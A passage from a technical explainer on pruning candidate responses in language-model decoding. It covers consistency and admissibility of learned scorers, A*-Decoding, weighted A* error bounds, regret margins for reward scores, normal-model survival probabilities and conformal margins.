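Consistency can also make beam search faster. The algorithm in *Best-First Beam Search* always extends the highest-scoring prefix, whatever its length. Once it has extended k prefixes of one length, it can delete all shorter ones, because their scores cannot rise enough for them to re-enter the beam. It runs about 30% faster than ordinary beam search in translation, and about ten times faster with a beam of 500. It returns the same response as ordinary beam search, so it is also wrong whenever ordinary beam search has discarded the best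 response.

*Beam Search* (2022) uses pathmax for a different guarantee, that widening the beam never produces a worse solution, as it can in ordinary beam search. Its variant, monobeam, continues until no node on the beam has a lower estimated cost than the best solution found so far. It may still miss the best possible solution.

### Why an accurate value model must be inconsistent

Let V(y) be the true average final score from prefix y. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) writes it as a one-step recursion:

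V(y) = Σ p(a | y) V(ya) + p(end | y) F(y), with the sum over next tokens a.

So the value of a prefix is the average of the values one step later, weighted by the language model's probabilities. Suppose three next tokens are possible:

| Next token | Probability | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 4 |
| second | 0.3 | 7 |
| third | 0.2 | 9.5 |

The value before the token is chosen is 2 + 2.1 + 1.9 = 6, and two of the three tokens raise it. Unless the numbers in an average are all equal, at least one of them is above the average. So if an accurate value model's estimate never rises, it must stay the same whichever token comes next, until the response ends. That happens only if every response the language model can write from that prompt gets the same score.

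All N responses to a prompt start from the same value, V of the empty prefix, and each ends at its own F score, so the value of the response that F ranks first has risen most in total. An early cut keeps the prefixes whose values have risen most so far, so it may discard that response if most of its rise comes later.

Real scorers only approximate V. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on full responses may give arbitrary scores to prefixes, so it needn't satisfy consistency or the averaging rule. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that ordinary reward models' prefix scores were close to arbitrary. Given only the first half of each of two responses, the models picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time, depending on the base model.

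Nikulkov then trained reward models with two extra penalties, one on the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and one on the gap between scores at neighbouring tokens. Ideally, the scores would form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the current one. For the largest model, accuracy on half-responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed at about 93.5%. The average squared change in score per token fell from 0.99 to 0.01.

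So the scores became much smoother, but they could still rise. In one test, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers had a 10 in place of the 8. The new model's score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. That is reasonable for a prediction of the final score, but a consistent scorer's estimate could not recover. Nikulkov also found that the intermediate scores were only approximately equal to the expected final score.

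*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer toward a different target that is consistent, V(y) = max V(ya), where the maximum is over next tokens. A scorer that satisfied this exactly, and matched F on finished responses, would equal M(y). Its score would stay level along the best continuation and never rise along any other. The paper's model also scores every possible next token in a single call, which cut the average generation time on a summarisation dataset from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds. As with MaxCode, the trained network can still underpredict its target.

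### A\*-Decoding: consistency by construction

Chatziveroglou's A\*-Decoding has a consistent heuristic even though it relies on PRM scores, which rise and fall. With h = 1 − r, where r is the PRM score, the cost of a step from s to s′ is

c(s, s′) = max(0, h(s) − h(s′)).

If h falls, c(s, s′) equals the amount of the fall, so c(s, s′) + h(s′) = h(s). If h rises or stays the same, c(s, s′) = 0 and h(s) ≤ h(s′). The consistency condition holds in both cases. But this argument doesn't depend on what r measures, so the condition would also hold if r were a random number between 0 and 1. Here h determines c, unlike on a road map, where the roads have lengths before anyone chooses a heuristic.

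With a consistent scorer, f never falls along a path, so the first finished response the search selects has the lowest f among all those still reachable in its graph. This is the response whose PRM score has fallen least in total. Suppose one response has PRM scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Both start with an f of 0.5, but the second response's drop from 0.5 to 0.4 raises its f to 0.6. The search therefore returns the first, although the second has a much higher final PRM score. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee the best final PRM score, let alone the best F.

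Consistency also doesn't make this heuristic admissible, because h is not zero at the goal. A finished response with a PRM score of 0.9 still has h = 0.1. Chatziveroglou doesn't claim the heuristic is admissible, and writes that the method allows heuristics that "may trade strict admissibility for greater informativeness and efficiency".

The guarantee also covers only the prefixes that the search keeps. The recommended setting samples 16 continuations of each prefix but keeps only the first five prefixes to reach each depth. In a test with one small model, a limit of five gave better accuracy than ten or twenty. Chatziveroglou attributes this to a narrow graph leaving more of the budget for searching deeper.

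The main experiments used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and four small models that are now old. Best-of-N generated 64 complete solutions and chose among them with a PRM:

| Model | Best-of-N accuracy | A\*-Decoding accuracy | Best-of-N tokens | A\*-Decoding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 64.4% | 30,783 | 35,365 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 76.4% | 35,150 | 37,567 |
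| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.2% | 83.0% | 38,558 | 28,307 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | 88.2% | 33,344 | 23,037 |

A\*-Decoding was clearly better on the Llama models. On the stronger Qwen models it was slightly less accurate but used about 30% fewer tokens. Particle filtering, which samples the next steps with weights based on PRM scores, came within a point of A\*-Decoding on both Llama models. Particle filtering has no consistency-based guarantee, so the gain over best-of-N probably comes from using the PRM during generation.

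Chatziveroglou also replaced the 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 1.5-billion-parameter one on 100 of the problems. The heuristic is equally consistent with either PRM, but the larger one gave much higher accuracy at every token budget.

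## Inadmissible scorers whose error is bounded

Few learned scorers are admissible for every candidate. When a heuristic violates admissibility by a limited amount, search theory provides a bound on how much worse the final answer can be. The oldest bound is a ratio, and a later one is a difference, which is the only meaningful form for most reward scores.

### Weighted A\*

*Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph* (Pohl, 1970) ranks open nodes by (1 − ω)g + ωh, where g is the distance already travelled, h is the heuristic estimate of the distance remaining, and ω runs from 0 to 1. The search ignores h at ω = 0, is A\* at ω = 1/2, and ignores g at ω = 1. For ω < 1, dividing by 1 − ω keeps the order the same and gives the modern form, g + wh, with w = ω/(1 − ω). On the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, larger weights gave narrower searches and longer solutions.

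If h is admissible, wh may still overestimate when w is above 1. But the solution costs at most w times the optimum C\*. As in the proof for A\*, some node n on a best path is open until the search stops, and the search already knows the shortest distance g\*(n) to it. Writing h\*(n) for the true remaining distance,

g\*(n) + w h(n) ≤ w (g\*(n) + h\*(n)) = w C\*.

Since h is zero at a goal, a goal's rank is its cost, and the search takes n before any goal whose cost exceeds wC\*. If the best route is 20 km and w is 1.5, the search never returns a route longer than 30 km.

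The 1970 paper doesn't state this bound. It notes only that the search still finds a shortest path if wh never exceeds the true distance. A few years later, Pohl's *The Avoidance of (Relative) Catastrophe, Heuristic Competence, Genuine Dynamic Weighting* gave a bound of 1 + e for a weight that starts at 1 + e and shrinks toward 1 as the search goes deeper. The test problem was a tour of 20 cities whose shortest length was 246. With e = 0.6, which allows a tour up to 60% too long, the search expanded 53 nodes and returned a tour of 260, less than 6% too long. With e = 0.4, it expanded 474 nodes and returned a tour of 253. Without the extra weight, it stopped at 500 nodes without finding a tour. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) report a broad consensus that weighted A\* usually finds much better solutions than its bound guarantees, though they found very little published evidence for it.

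The proof assumes that the search has found the shortest distance to n, so the search may have to reopen nodes. As Chen and Sturtevant (2021) summarise in *Avoiding Re-expansions in Suboptimal Best-First Search*, the ratio w holds without reopening if h is consistent before the weighting, but may not hold if h is inconsistent.

Reopening can greatly increase the number of node expansions. In *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer ran weighted A\* on 35,360 path-finding problems on grid maps. With a weight of 10 and reopening, it made 3.28 times as many expansions as A\*, and 91% of them were repeats. Without reopening, it made 0.30 times as many as A\*.

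### Overestimates of at most e

Harris proved the additive version in 1974. Valenzano, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues (2013), in *Using Alternative Suboptimality Bounds in Heuristic Search*, restate and generalise it. Suppose h(n) ≤ h\*(n) + e at every node. For the open node n on a best path,

g\*(n) + h(n) ≤ g\*(n) + h\*(n) + e = C\* + e,

so A\* cannot return a solution that costs more than C\* + e. This proof also relies on reopening. Without it, Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer proved a weaker bound for any heuristic that is zero at goals. The extra cost is at most the total inconsistency along a best path, meaning the sum of the amounts by which the heuristic breaks the consistency condition at each step. Even with an admissible heuristic, that total can allow a solution whose cost is quadratic in the optimum.

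The loss from an overestimate can be smaller than the overestimate itself. Futuhi and Sturtevant show that two heuristics lead to the same search if they differ by the same constant at every node. Adding 5 to an admissible heuristic at every node, including the goals, produces overestimates of up to 5 but no loss, because only errors that vary between nodes can change which node comes first.

Neither bound includes a term for underestimates, which slow the search instead. *The Time Complexity of A\*, with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces* (Dinh, Dinh and colleagues, 2012) studies heuristics between (1 − ε₁)h\* and (1 + ε₂)h\*. In a tree where every node has b children and the nearest solution is d steps deep, A\* finds a solution at most (1 + ε₂)d steps deep. It expands at most 2b^((ε₁+ε₂)d) nodes, plus d times the number of near-optimal solutions. So the bound on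 the loss depends only on ε₂, but the bound on expansions grows with both errors. If near-optimal solutions are extremely common, A\* may expand almost as many nodes as brute force, however accurate the heuristic is.

Pohl's 1970 paper has a similar result for additive error. In a binary tree with the goal k steps away and a heuristic that is off by at most ε in either direction, the worst case is 2^ε × k + 1 expansions. With k = 10, that is 11 expansions for a perfect heuristic and 81 for ε = 3. The worst case occurs when the heuristic overestimates the distance along the path to the goal and underestimates it everywhere else. In terms of reward, the scorer underrates the best response and overrates the others.

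All these bounds depend on the list always containing a node from a best path. Ordinary beam search doesn't guarantee this, so it has no bound on the cost of its solution. *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search*, by Thomas, Wissow and colleagues, reports that all earlier methods with such bounds were forms of best-first search.

### A margin for reward scores

To convert the additive result to rewards, suppose that for finished responses P never understates F by more than u and never overstates it by more than o:

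F(y) − u ≤ P(y) ≤ F(y) + o.

Let a be the response that F ranks first and t the one with the highest P score. Then

P(a) ≥ F(a) − u ≥ F(t) − u ≥ P(t) − o − u.

The best response is therefore at most u + o below the top P score, and a system that keeps every candidate within that margin cannot discard it. If the system skips the full evaluation and returns t, then

F(t) ≥ P(t) − o ≥ P(a) − o ≥ F(a) − u − o,

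so the regret is at most u + o. A smaller margin would not be safe in general. With u = 3 and o = 1, P could give a 7 to a response worth 10 and a 10.9 to one worth 9.9, which puts the best response 3.9 below the top.

Here are the four responses from the earlier examples:

| Response | F | P | F − P | P + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
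| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

P understates A by 4 and overstates nothing, so u = 4 and o = 0. B has the highest P score, 7, so a margin of 4 puts the cutoff at 3. The system keeps A, B and C, safely drops D, and finds A after three full evaluations. A margin of 2 would have been enough here, but nobody could know that without the F scores.

The earlier filter discarded A because three candidates were inside the margin and it kept only the top two. Its regret was still within the bound of 4, because a top-k filter always keeps t and F then picks something at least as good. Bounded error therefore limits the regret of a single top-k cut on finished responses, but it doesn't ensure that the best one survives.

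For unfinished responses, M(y), the best F score still reachable from prefix y, replaces F(y). This can make u very large even for a perfect value model. In the earlier example, the endings of prefix X averaged 1 and the best scored 10, so the value model understated M by 9, and a margin of 9 on a ten-point scale prunes almost nothing.

### Using a fully scored response

Overstatement matters less once F has scored a response. P understates F by at most u, so F(y) ≤ P(y) + u, and P + u is an admissible scorer. If the best F score so far is b, the system can drop any response with P(y) + u < b, however large the overstatement bound o is.

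In the table, F first gives B an 8. D's bound is 6, so the system drops it, while C and A have bounds of 10 and 9 and stay. The result is the same as with the margin, because o is zero. Now suppose P had given D an 8, and the batch also had a response E with an F score of 2 and a P score of 1. Then o is 5, the margin is 9 and the cut is −1, so the margin rule drops nothing. With an incumbent, F scores D first and gives it a 3, then gives B an 8. E's bound is 1 + 4 = 5, so the system still drops E, and overrating D adds one evaluation.

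The system can also stop earlier in exchange for some regret. If it stops once every remaining response has P(y) + u ≤ b + γ, its regret is at most γ. On the original four responses:

| Regret allowed (γ) | Responses F scores | Returned | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, C, A | A | 0 |
| 1 | B, C | B | 1 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 |

A best-first search over prefixes has a similar guarantee. In *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, Dechter and Pearl analyse searches that may rank unfinished paths arbitrarily but must rank finished paths by their true cost. With costs to minimise replaced by scores to maximise, their theorem implies that the returned response has an F score at least as high as the lowest score given to any prefix of the best response. One of those prefixes stays on the list until the search stops, so the search can only select a finished response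 that scores at least as high.

In the earlier beam-search example, the best response had partial rewards of 3 and 5 before its final 9. A best-first search over those responses returns B, which scores 7, though the theorem guarantees only a score of at least 3. This guarantee holds even if the scorer overrates any other prefix, but the search must keep every open prefix, so it uses the memory and computation that pruning is meant to save.

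When an admissible scorer U exists, it can be used to bound the error of a learned scorer. Valenzano, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues do this for costs by capping the learned estimate at γ above the admissible one. They tested the method with a hand-designed inadmissible heuristic on 280 planning problems where every action cost 1. An optimal search solved 132 within the time and memory limits. Allowing plans up to 25 actions longer than necessary raised this to 191 with the admissible heuristic alone and 213 with the capped one.

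The reward version uses the higher of P(y) and U(y) − γ. Suppose F is the number of tests a program passes out of 100, the incumbent passes 93, and γ is 3. Another program has failed 5 tests so far, so its upper bound U is 95. If a learned predictor expects it to pass 80, the combined score is 92 and the system drops the program. The program might have passed 95, which would make the loss 2, but the loss can never reach 3. If the system used the predictor's score alone, the loss would have no such limit. For most reward models, the known upper bounds are so loose that U − γ would nearly always exceed P, and the learned score would then have no effect.

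### Why ratios fail and differences survive

A bound like "at least 90% of the best score" requires a meaningful zero. Road distance has one, since a distance of zero means that the traveller has arrived. Bradley–Terry scores do not, because only the differences between them matter. Take two responses that score 10 and 8:

| Change to both scores | Best | Other | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
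| none | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 2 |
| add 100 | 110 | 108 | 0.98 | 2 |
| subtract 9 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 2 |

All three rows describe the same preferences. The second response would fail a 90% guarantee in the first row but meet it in the second row.

Weighting also has no effect on the search when rewards arrive only at the end. Weighted A\* changes the balance between g and h, but here h alone ranks the prefixes, so multiplying every estimate by 1.5 keeps them in the same order. The multiplication also makes negative estimates less optimistic, since −2 becomes −3.

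Ratios are meaningful when the full evaluator's score has a natural zero, as with the number of tests passed or the probability of a correct answer. A program that passes 81 tests has 90% of the score of one that passes 90, and adding a constant to the scores would change what they count.

When regret is a difference between Bradley–Terry scores, the model predicts that a person would prefer the best response to the returned one 73% of the time at a regret of 1 and 98% of the time at a regret of 4. So a bound of u + o = 4 is valid but allows a response that people would almost always reject in favour of the best one.

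The margin rule also holds if every P score shifts by a constant. Adding 100 to each score lowers u by 100 and raises o by 100, so their sum stays the same. Either u or o can be negative. In Sun and colleagues' bank-account example, the partial reward was 5.27 below the final reward for the refusal and 1.38 below it for the other response, so u = 5.27, o = −1.38, and the margin is 3.89. The gap in partial rewards was 4.80, which is larger than the margin, so dropping the other response was safe.

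The incumbent rule is more fragile, because it compares a P score with an F score. Suppose a new prompt lowers all the P scores in the table by 100 and the system still uses u = 4. After F gives B an 8, every other bound is below −80, and the system discards A. To correct for an unknown shift, the system can use a response z that both scorers have rated:

F(y) ≤ P(y) + [F(z) − P(z)] + u + o.

With the shifted scores, B's F score is 101 above its P score, so A's bound is −95 + 101 + 4 = 10 and A stays. But the formula now includes o again, so a designer can rely on u alone only by knowing how the two scales line up for that prompt. Shifts are also the only change to the scores that these rules can handle. If P is a judge's mark out of ten and F is a Bradley–Terry score, a designer has to convert one to the other's units before u and o are meaningful.

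### Average error and worst-case error

The guarantees hold only if u and o are true maximums, which are usually unknown for a learned scorer. Valenzano, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues say there are no known bounds on the error of the machine-learned heuristic they tested. Developers typically report an average error or a correlation on test data, and neither is much help in estimating u.

Suppose a batch has 100 responses. For 99 of them, F is spread evenly from 2 to 8 and P is off by only 0.1. The last response is the best, with an F score of 9, but P gives it a 3. The usual summaries look excellent:

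| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 0.16 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.61 |
| Correlation between P and F | 0.94 |
| Largest understatement (u) | 6 |

A designer who relied on the average error might choose a seemingly generous margin of 1, and the system would discard the best response. If P overstates the scores of some other responses by 0.1, the safe margin is 6.1. The top P score is then about 8.1, so the cutoff is about 2. Because of one large error, the safe rule sends nearly the whole batch to F and saves almost no computation.

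An average error limits u only weakly. If the average absolute error over N responses is m, one response could account for all the error, so u can be as large as N × m. In this example that is about 16, more than the whole range of the scale. The root-mean-square error r gives a limit of √N × r, which is 6.1 here, only just above the true value. Both limits grow with N, so for a given average error they are weakest in the large batches where pruning would save the most.

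The errors that matter are the understatement of a and the overstatement of t. The gap between their P scores is exactly

P(t) − P(a) = [F(a) − P(a)] + [P(t) − F(t)] − [F(a) − F(t)].

The last term is the regret from returning t, so a large true lead makes the scorer less likely to discard the best response. In the 100-response example, the lead is only about 1, far too small to offset an understatement of 6. Large errors on the other 98 responses would not change the gap between a and t as long as t stayed on top.

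P is also more likely to understate the best response by a large amount than it is most other responses. Among responses with the same P score, the one F ranks highest is the one P understates most. Such ties are common when scores are coarse, as they are with Landesberg's judge. Similarly, among responses with the same F score, the one P ranks highest is the one it overstates most. An average error over all responses gives these cases no extra weight.

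Testing on more prompts cannot establish the maximum error. If the largest understatement over 1,000 prompts is 3, the next prompt may still produce a 6. Pohl compared the problem to rounding errors in numerical computing, where the worst case is possible but unlikely in any one calculation, and wrote that the statistical version is very difficult to analyse for search graphs. The statistical analysis is easier for a single cut on a batch of responses, because a designer can measure how far the best response's P score falls below the top P score on each test prompt. A margin that covers 99% of those gaps may be much smaller than u + o, but it gives only a probability that the best response survives.

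## The probability that one cut removes the best candidate

A designer who doesn't know P's largest error can still estimate how often one cut will remove the best response. The estimate needs either an assumption about how P and F vary together or measurements from similar prompts.

### A model with normally distributed scores

Suppose that P and F follow a joint normal distribution across the responses to one prompt, with correlation ρ. Shifting or rescaling either score leaves the rankings unchanged, so let both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response with F score f then has

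P = ρf + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is a standard normal draw unrelated to F.

The best of N responses has an F score of about m, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, so its P score is centred on ρm. If the filter keeps k responses, the cutoff t is roughly the P score that a fraction k/N of responses exceed. The best response survives if its P score is above t, which gives

survival ≈ Φ((ρm − t)/√(1 − ρ²)),

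where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists m = 2.51 for N = 100. Keeping 10 of the 100 candidates sets the threshold t at 1.28. With ρ = 0.5, the probability that the best candidate survives the cut is Φ((1.25 − 1.28)/0.87), or about 0.49.

| ρ | Survival by the formula | Survival by the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
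| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The formula underestimates the risk at high correlations because it replaces the best F score with its average. In some batches the best response is only slightly better than the rest, and an accurate scorer makes most of its wrong discards in those batches. The full calculation uses the best response's actual scores, f and p. Each of the other N − 1 responses beats it on P with probability Pr(P > p | F < f), and it survives if at most k − 1 of them do. Averaging this binomial probability over f and p gives the last column. At ρ = 0.9, the risk of losing the best response is about 4%, compared with the formula's estimate of 1%.

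A larger batch can raise or lower the best candidate's chance of surviving the cut, depending on whether the designer fixes the fraction kept or the number kept. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, keeping 10% gives a survival probability of about 0.65, but keeping 10 responses gives about 0.21. If k/N stays fixed as N grows, t stays the same while m keeps rising, so the survival probability tends to 1. If k stays fixed, t rises almost as fast as m and therefore faster than ρm, so the survival probability tends to 0.

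The most severe cut keeps only one response. In simulations from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a scorer with a correlation of 0.25 ranks the best response first 58% of the time when there are 2 responses and 11% of the time when there are 20. To rank the best response first half the time, a scorer needs a correlation of 0.78 for 10 responses and 0.91 for 100.

Landesberg's judge picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, which provides a rough check on the model. The judge's correlation within a prompt was 0.27, and the simulations give 34.5% for a correlation of 0.25. The normal model therefore slightly overestimates the judge's success rate, perhaps because the judge produced so many ties. With the judge's overall correlation of 0.47, the model would have predicted a rate above 40%.

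### Keeping a good response instead of the best one

Statisticians studied this problem in the 1980s for objects whose quality is expensive to measure. *Selection using a dichotomized auxiliary variate* (Rogers, 1985) describes a rule, published by Yeo and David in 1984, that measures a cheaper, related characteristic and keeps the s objects with the highest values. Yeo and David calculated the probability that these objects include the k best, which is the survival probability when k = 1. Their rule needs only the ranks of the cheap measurements, as *Selection Conditional on Associated Measurements* (1983) points out. Rogers studied a fixed cutoff instead and found that the chance of keeping all of the k best tends to zero if k grows in proportion to the number of objects. A filter with a reasonable chance of keeping the single best response may therefore have almost no chance of keeping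 the whole top 5%.

*Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics* (Nagaraja and David) gives the distribution of the highest quality among the objects kept. *Distribution of extremal order statistics from large subsets of concomitants* (Wang and Nagaraja, 2010) treats the kept and dropped groups together. A wrongful discard occurs when the best dropped object is better than the best kept one, so the joint distribution of these two maxima gives both the probability that the best candidate survives and the regret.

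The probability of losing the best response can be high even when the average regret is small. With ρ = 0.5 and 10 of 100 responses kept, the filter loses the best response half the time in the normal model. The best surviving response still has an expected F score of about 2.2, compared with 2.5 for the best of all 100, so the average regret is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Keeping ten at random would give an expected best of 1.5.

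Ordinal optimisation, which Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili introduced in 1992 for choosing designs by simulation, uses this difference. It selects by rank and requires only a good design, not the best, which its users call goal softening. In *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem*, Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2021) count a selection as successful if at least one of the k candidates kept is in the best fraction α of the population. They assume that a higher P score always shifts the distribution of F upward. The probability of success then lies between 1 − (1 − α)^k, for a useless scorer, and 1 − (1 − α)^N, for a perfect one.

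Keeping 10 of 100 candidates with α = 5% gives limits of 0.40 and 0.99. At ρ = 0.5, the normal model gives a success probability of about 0.88, far above the 0.49 probability of keeping the single best candidate.

Chin and colleagues also calculate how many candidates give a 90% chance that the one with the highest P score is in the best 1%. In the normal model, 2,188 are enough at ρ = 0.9, about 108 million at ρ = 0.6, and about 10³² at ρ = 0.3. With a weak scorer, keeping more candidates is therefore much more practical than generating more.

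Success provably depends on the joint distribution of the scores P and F only through its copula, which is the joint distribution of their percentiles. Applying an increasing transformation to either score therefore leaves the probability of success unchanged. This suits reward scores, which have no natural unit, and means the scores needn't be normally distributed. But the relationship between their percentiles still matters a great deal, especially at the top.

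Suppose P and F agree on the order of three-quarters of pairs. If their copula is normal, ρ is about 0.71, and the response with the highest P score out of 1,000 is in the best 1% about half the time. This probability tends to 1 as N grows. Chin and colleagues contrast this with the Frank copula, under which an exceptional P score is hardly better evidence than a high one. With the same pairwise agreement, the probability never exceeds 5.6%, however many responses the system generates. Keeping the top ten raises the limit to about 44%. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the same for both scorers. In *The noisy secretary problem and some results on extreme concomitant variables*, Krieger and Samuel-Cahn (2012) likewise found that results for noisy selection depend on the distribution, and that the chance of finding the single best candidate often goes to zero as the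 number of candidates grows.

If F is also a noisy measure of what people want, as it may be, running it after the filter can make the final selection worse. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) gives an example where true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A first test has an error of up to 1/4 in either direction, and a second test up to 1/5. Accepting the top 5% on the first test alone gives a higher average quality than sending the top 10% to the second test and accepting the better half. The two-stage procedure does not use the first score once a candidate has passed, and the best combination of the two scores could not do worse than the first score alone.

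### An exponential bound on the risk

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* bounds the risk without assuming normal scores. It considers N beams, meaning unfinished responses, each scored partway through a reasoning step. P is the partial reward at that point, and F is the reward at the end of the step. The argument runs as follows:

1. The final reward is an increasing function of the partial reward plus noise, Fᵢ = g(Pᵢ) + ηᵢ.
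2. The noise terms are independent and σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that large deviations are no more likely than the bounds for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ allow.
3. The expected partial rewards put the beams in the same order as the expected final rewards. The best beam leads its nearest rival by Δ > 0 in expected partial reward.
4. The filter can drop the best beam only if at least one rival has a higher partial reward.
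5. The difference between two independent noise terms is √2σ-sub-Gaussian, so the probability that a given rival overtakes the best beam is at most exp(−Δ²/4σ²).
6. There are N − 1 rivals, and the probability that any of them overtakes is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

The result is

Pr(best beam dropped) ≤ (N − 1) exp(−Δ²/4σ²).

A bound above 1 carries no information, and this one is above 1 until the lead is several times the noise:

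| N | Lead at which the bound falls below 1 | Lead needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1σ | 4.0σ |
| 64 | 4.1σ | 5.3σ |
| 1,000 | 5.3σ | 6.3σ |

Much of the bound's looseness comes from step 4, which counts any rival overtaking the best beam as a failure. A filter that keeps 16 of 64 beams drops the best only if at least 16 rivals overtake it. If the noise is normal and the 63 rivals have equal expected scores, a lead of about 2.3σ is enough to keep the risk of dropping the best beam to 5%. That is less than half the lead the bound requires. The bound is also useless when two beams are almost equally good, because Δ is then close to zero, even though losing one of them would do little harm.

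*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a beam search keeps no viable prefix. Suppose one viable prefix competes with 63 others, its expected score is 2σ above each of theirs, and the noise is normal. The viable prefix scores below its own expectation with probability 0.5. Independently, each rival has a 2.3% chance of scoring above that expectation, so the chance that at least one does is 77%. A search that keeps one prefix therefore loses the viable one with probability at least 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.38. The exponential upper bound is 23 here, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The 2σ lead includes the scorer's bias, so a scorer that systematically overrates bad prefixes reduces the lead and increases the risk.

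*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) constructs a case where the third premise fails. A model writes the correct answer with probability 1/8 and a wrong one with probability 7/8, and the search keeps whichever answer appears more often among N samples. The correct answer survives only if it makes up at least half of the samples. Its expected share is 1/8, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most 1/4. The search therefore discards the correct answer with probability at least 3/4 for any N.

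Averaging repeated scores reduces σ but doesn't correct the ranking when the scorer prefers the wrong candidate. In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model score possible next cities on 24 travelling-salesman problems, in which the aim is to find the shortest tour of 50 cities. At points where the best next city was not the nearest one, its average rank was 5.11 both with one score per city and with the average of 16 scores. Keeping the top four cities removed the best one 57.5% of the time with one score and 64.4% of the time with 16.

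Qian and colleagues also work out how large a lead must be to guarantee a deletion when the scorer is biased by up to L in either direction. Their rule requires an apparent lead of more than 2L, because bias alone could produce a lead of up to 2L. Bias can also make a true lead of Δ look like Δ − 2L, so the true lead must exceed 4L, even with unlimited repetitions.

The third premise also has a more basic problem. A reward model normally gives a fixed text the same score every time, so the randomness must come from sampling the text. But responses sampled independently from one prompt all have the same expected partial reward before the language model writes them, as do continuations of the same prefix, so Δ, taken literally, is zero among them.

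The paper also treats the noise inconsistently. In the first premise, η describes how the final reward F scatters around the value that P predicts. Step 5 depends instead on how partial rewards scatter around their own averages, which η doesn't determine. Later the paper describes σ as the size of the noise per token, which is a third quantity. The bound does follow if each partial reward equals a fixed mean plus independent σ-sub-Gaussian noise, and "best" refers to the highest mean. But this covers the beam that is best on average, whereas a wrongful discard concerns the beam that would have finished best, perhaps because of a lucky continuation after the cut.

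### The effect of prefix length

The paper's abstract says that the risk falls exponentially with the length of the prefix, but length doesn't appear in the bound. It enters if we also assume that the reward is a sum of token scores, that the best beam gains an average of at least d per token on each rival, and that the noise per token has standard deviation s. After τ tokens the lead is τd and the noise is √τ s, so Δ²/σ² = τd²/s² and the bound falls exponentially with τ. With 64 beams, bringing the bound down to 5% takes about 115 tokens if d is half of s, but about 2,900 tokens if d is a tenth of s.

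The paper uses a similar model to predict the correlation between partial and final rewards. Let a response have L tokens whose scores are independent and have the same variance s². The partial reward P is the sum of the first τ scores, and the final reward F is the sum of all L. The tokens after the cut are independent of P, so only the first τ contribute to the covariance, which is τs². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

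ρ = τs² / (√τ s × √L s) = √(τ/L).

A correlation of 0.8 therefore requires 64% of the tokens. Sums of many independent scores are close to normal, so this ρ can go into the normal model. The table shows the survival probability when a filter keeps 10 of 100 responses:

| Share of tokens read | ρ | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 81% | 0.90 | 0.96 |

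Under this model, cutting early saves a lot of computation but loses the best response most of the time. With real rewards, an early score may be more informative than √(τ/L) implies if some responses are better from beginning to end, or less informative if the reward depends mostly on the final answer. The paper reports that its measured correlations follow the √(τ/L) trend.

### A margin measured on other prompts

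Conformal prediction avoids these assumptions by measuring the scorer's errors on held-out examples. Here is the recipe for a single cut:

1. Collect 99 prompts of the kind that the system will receive.
2. For each one, generate N responses and run both P and F on all of them.
3. Record the gap between the highest P score and the P score of the response that F ranks first.
4. Sort the 99 gaps and use the 90th smallest as the margin.

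On a new prompt, the system keeps every response whose P score is within that margin of the highest P score. It keeps the best response with a probability of at least 90%.

This follows from ranking the new prompt's gap together with the other 99. If the 100 prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls within the margin if its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument holds for any distribution of scores and any scorer, however biased. For n prompts and a target Q, the margin is the kth smallest gap, where k is (n + 1)Q rounded up. A 90% target needs at least 9 prompts and a 99% target at least 99. With the minimum number, the margin is the largest gap.

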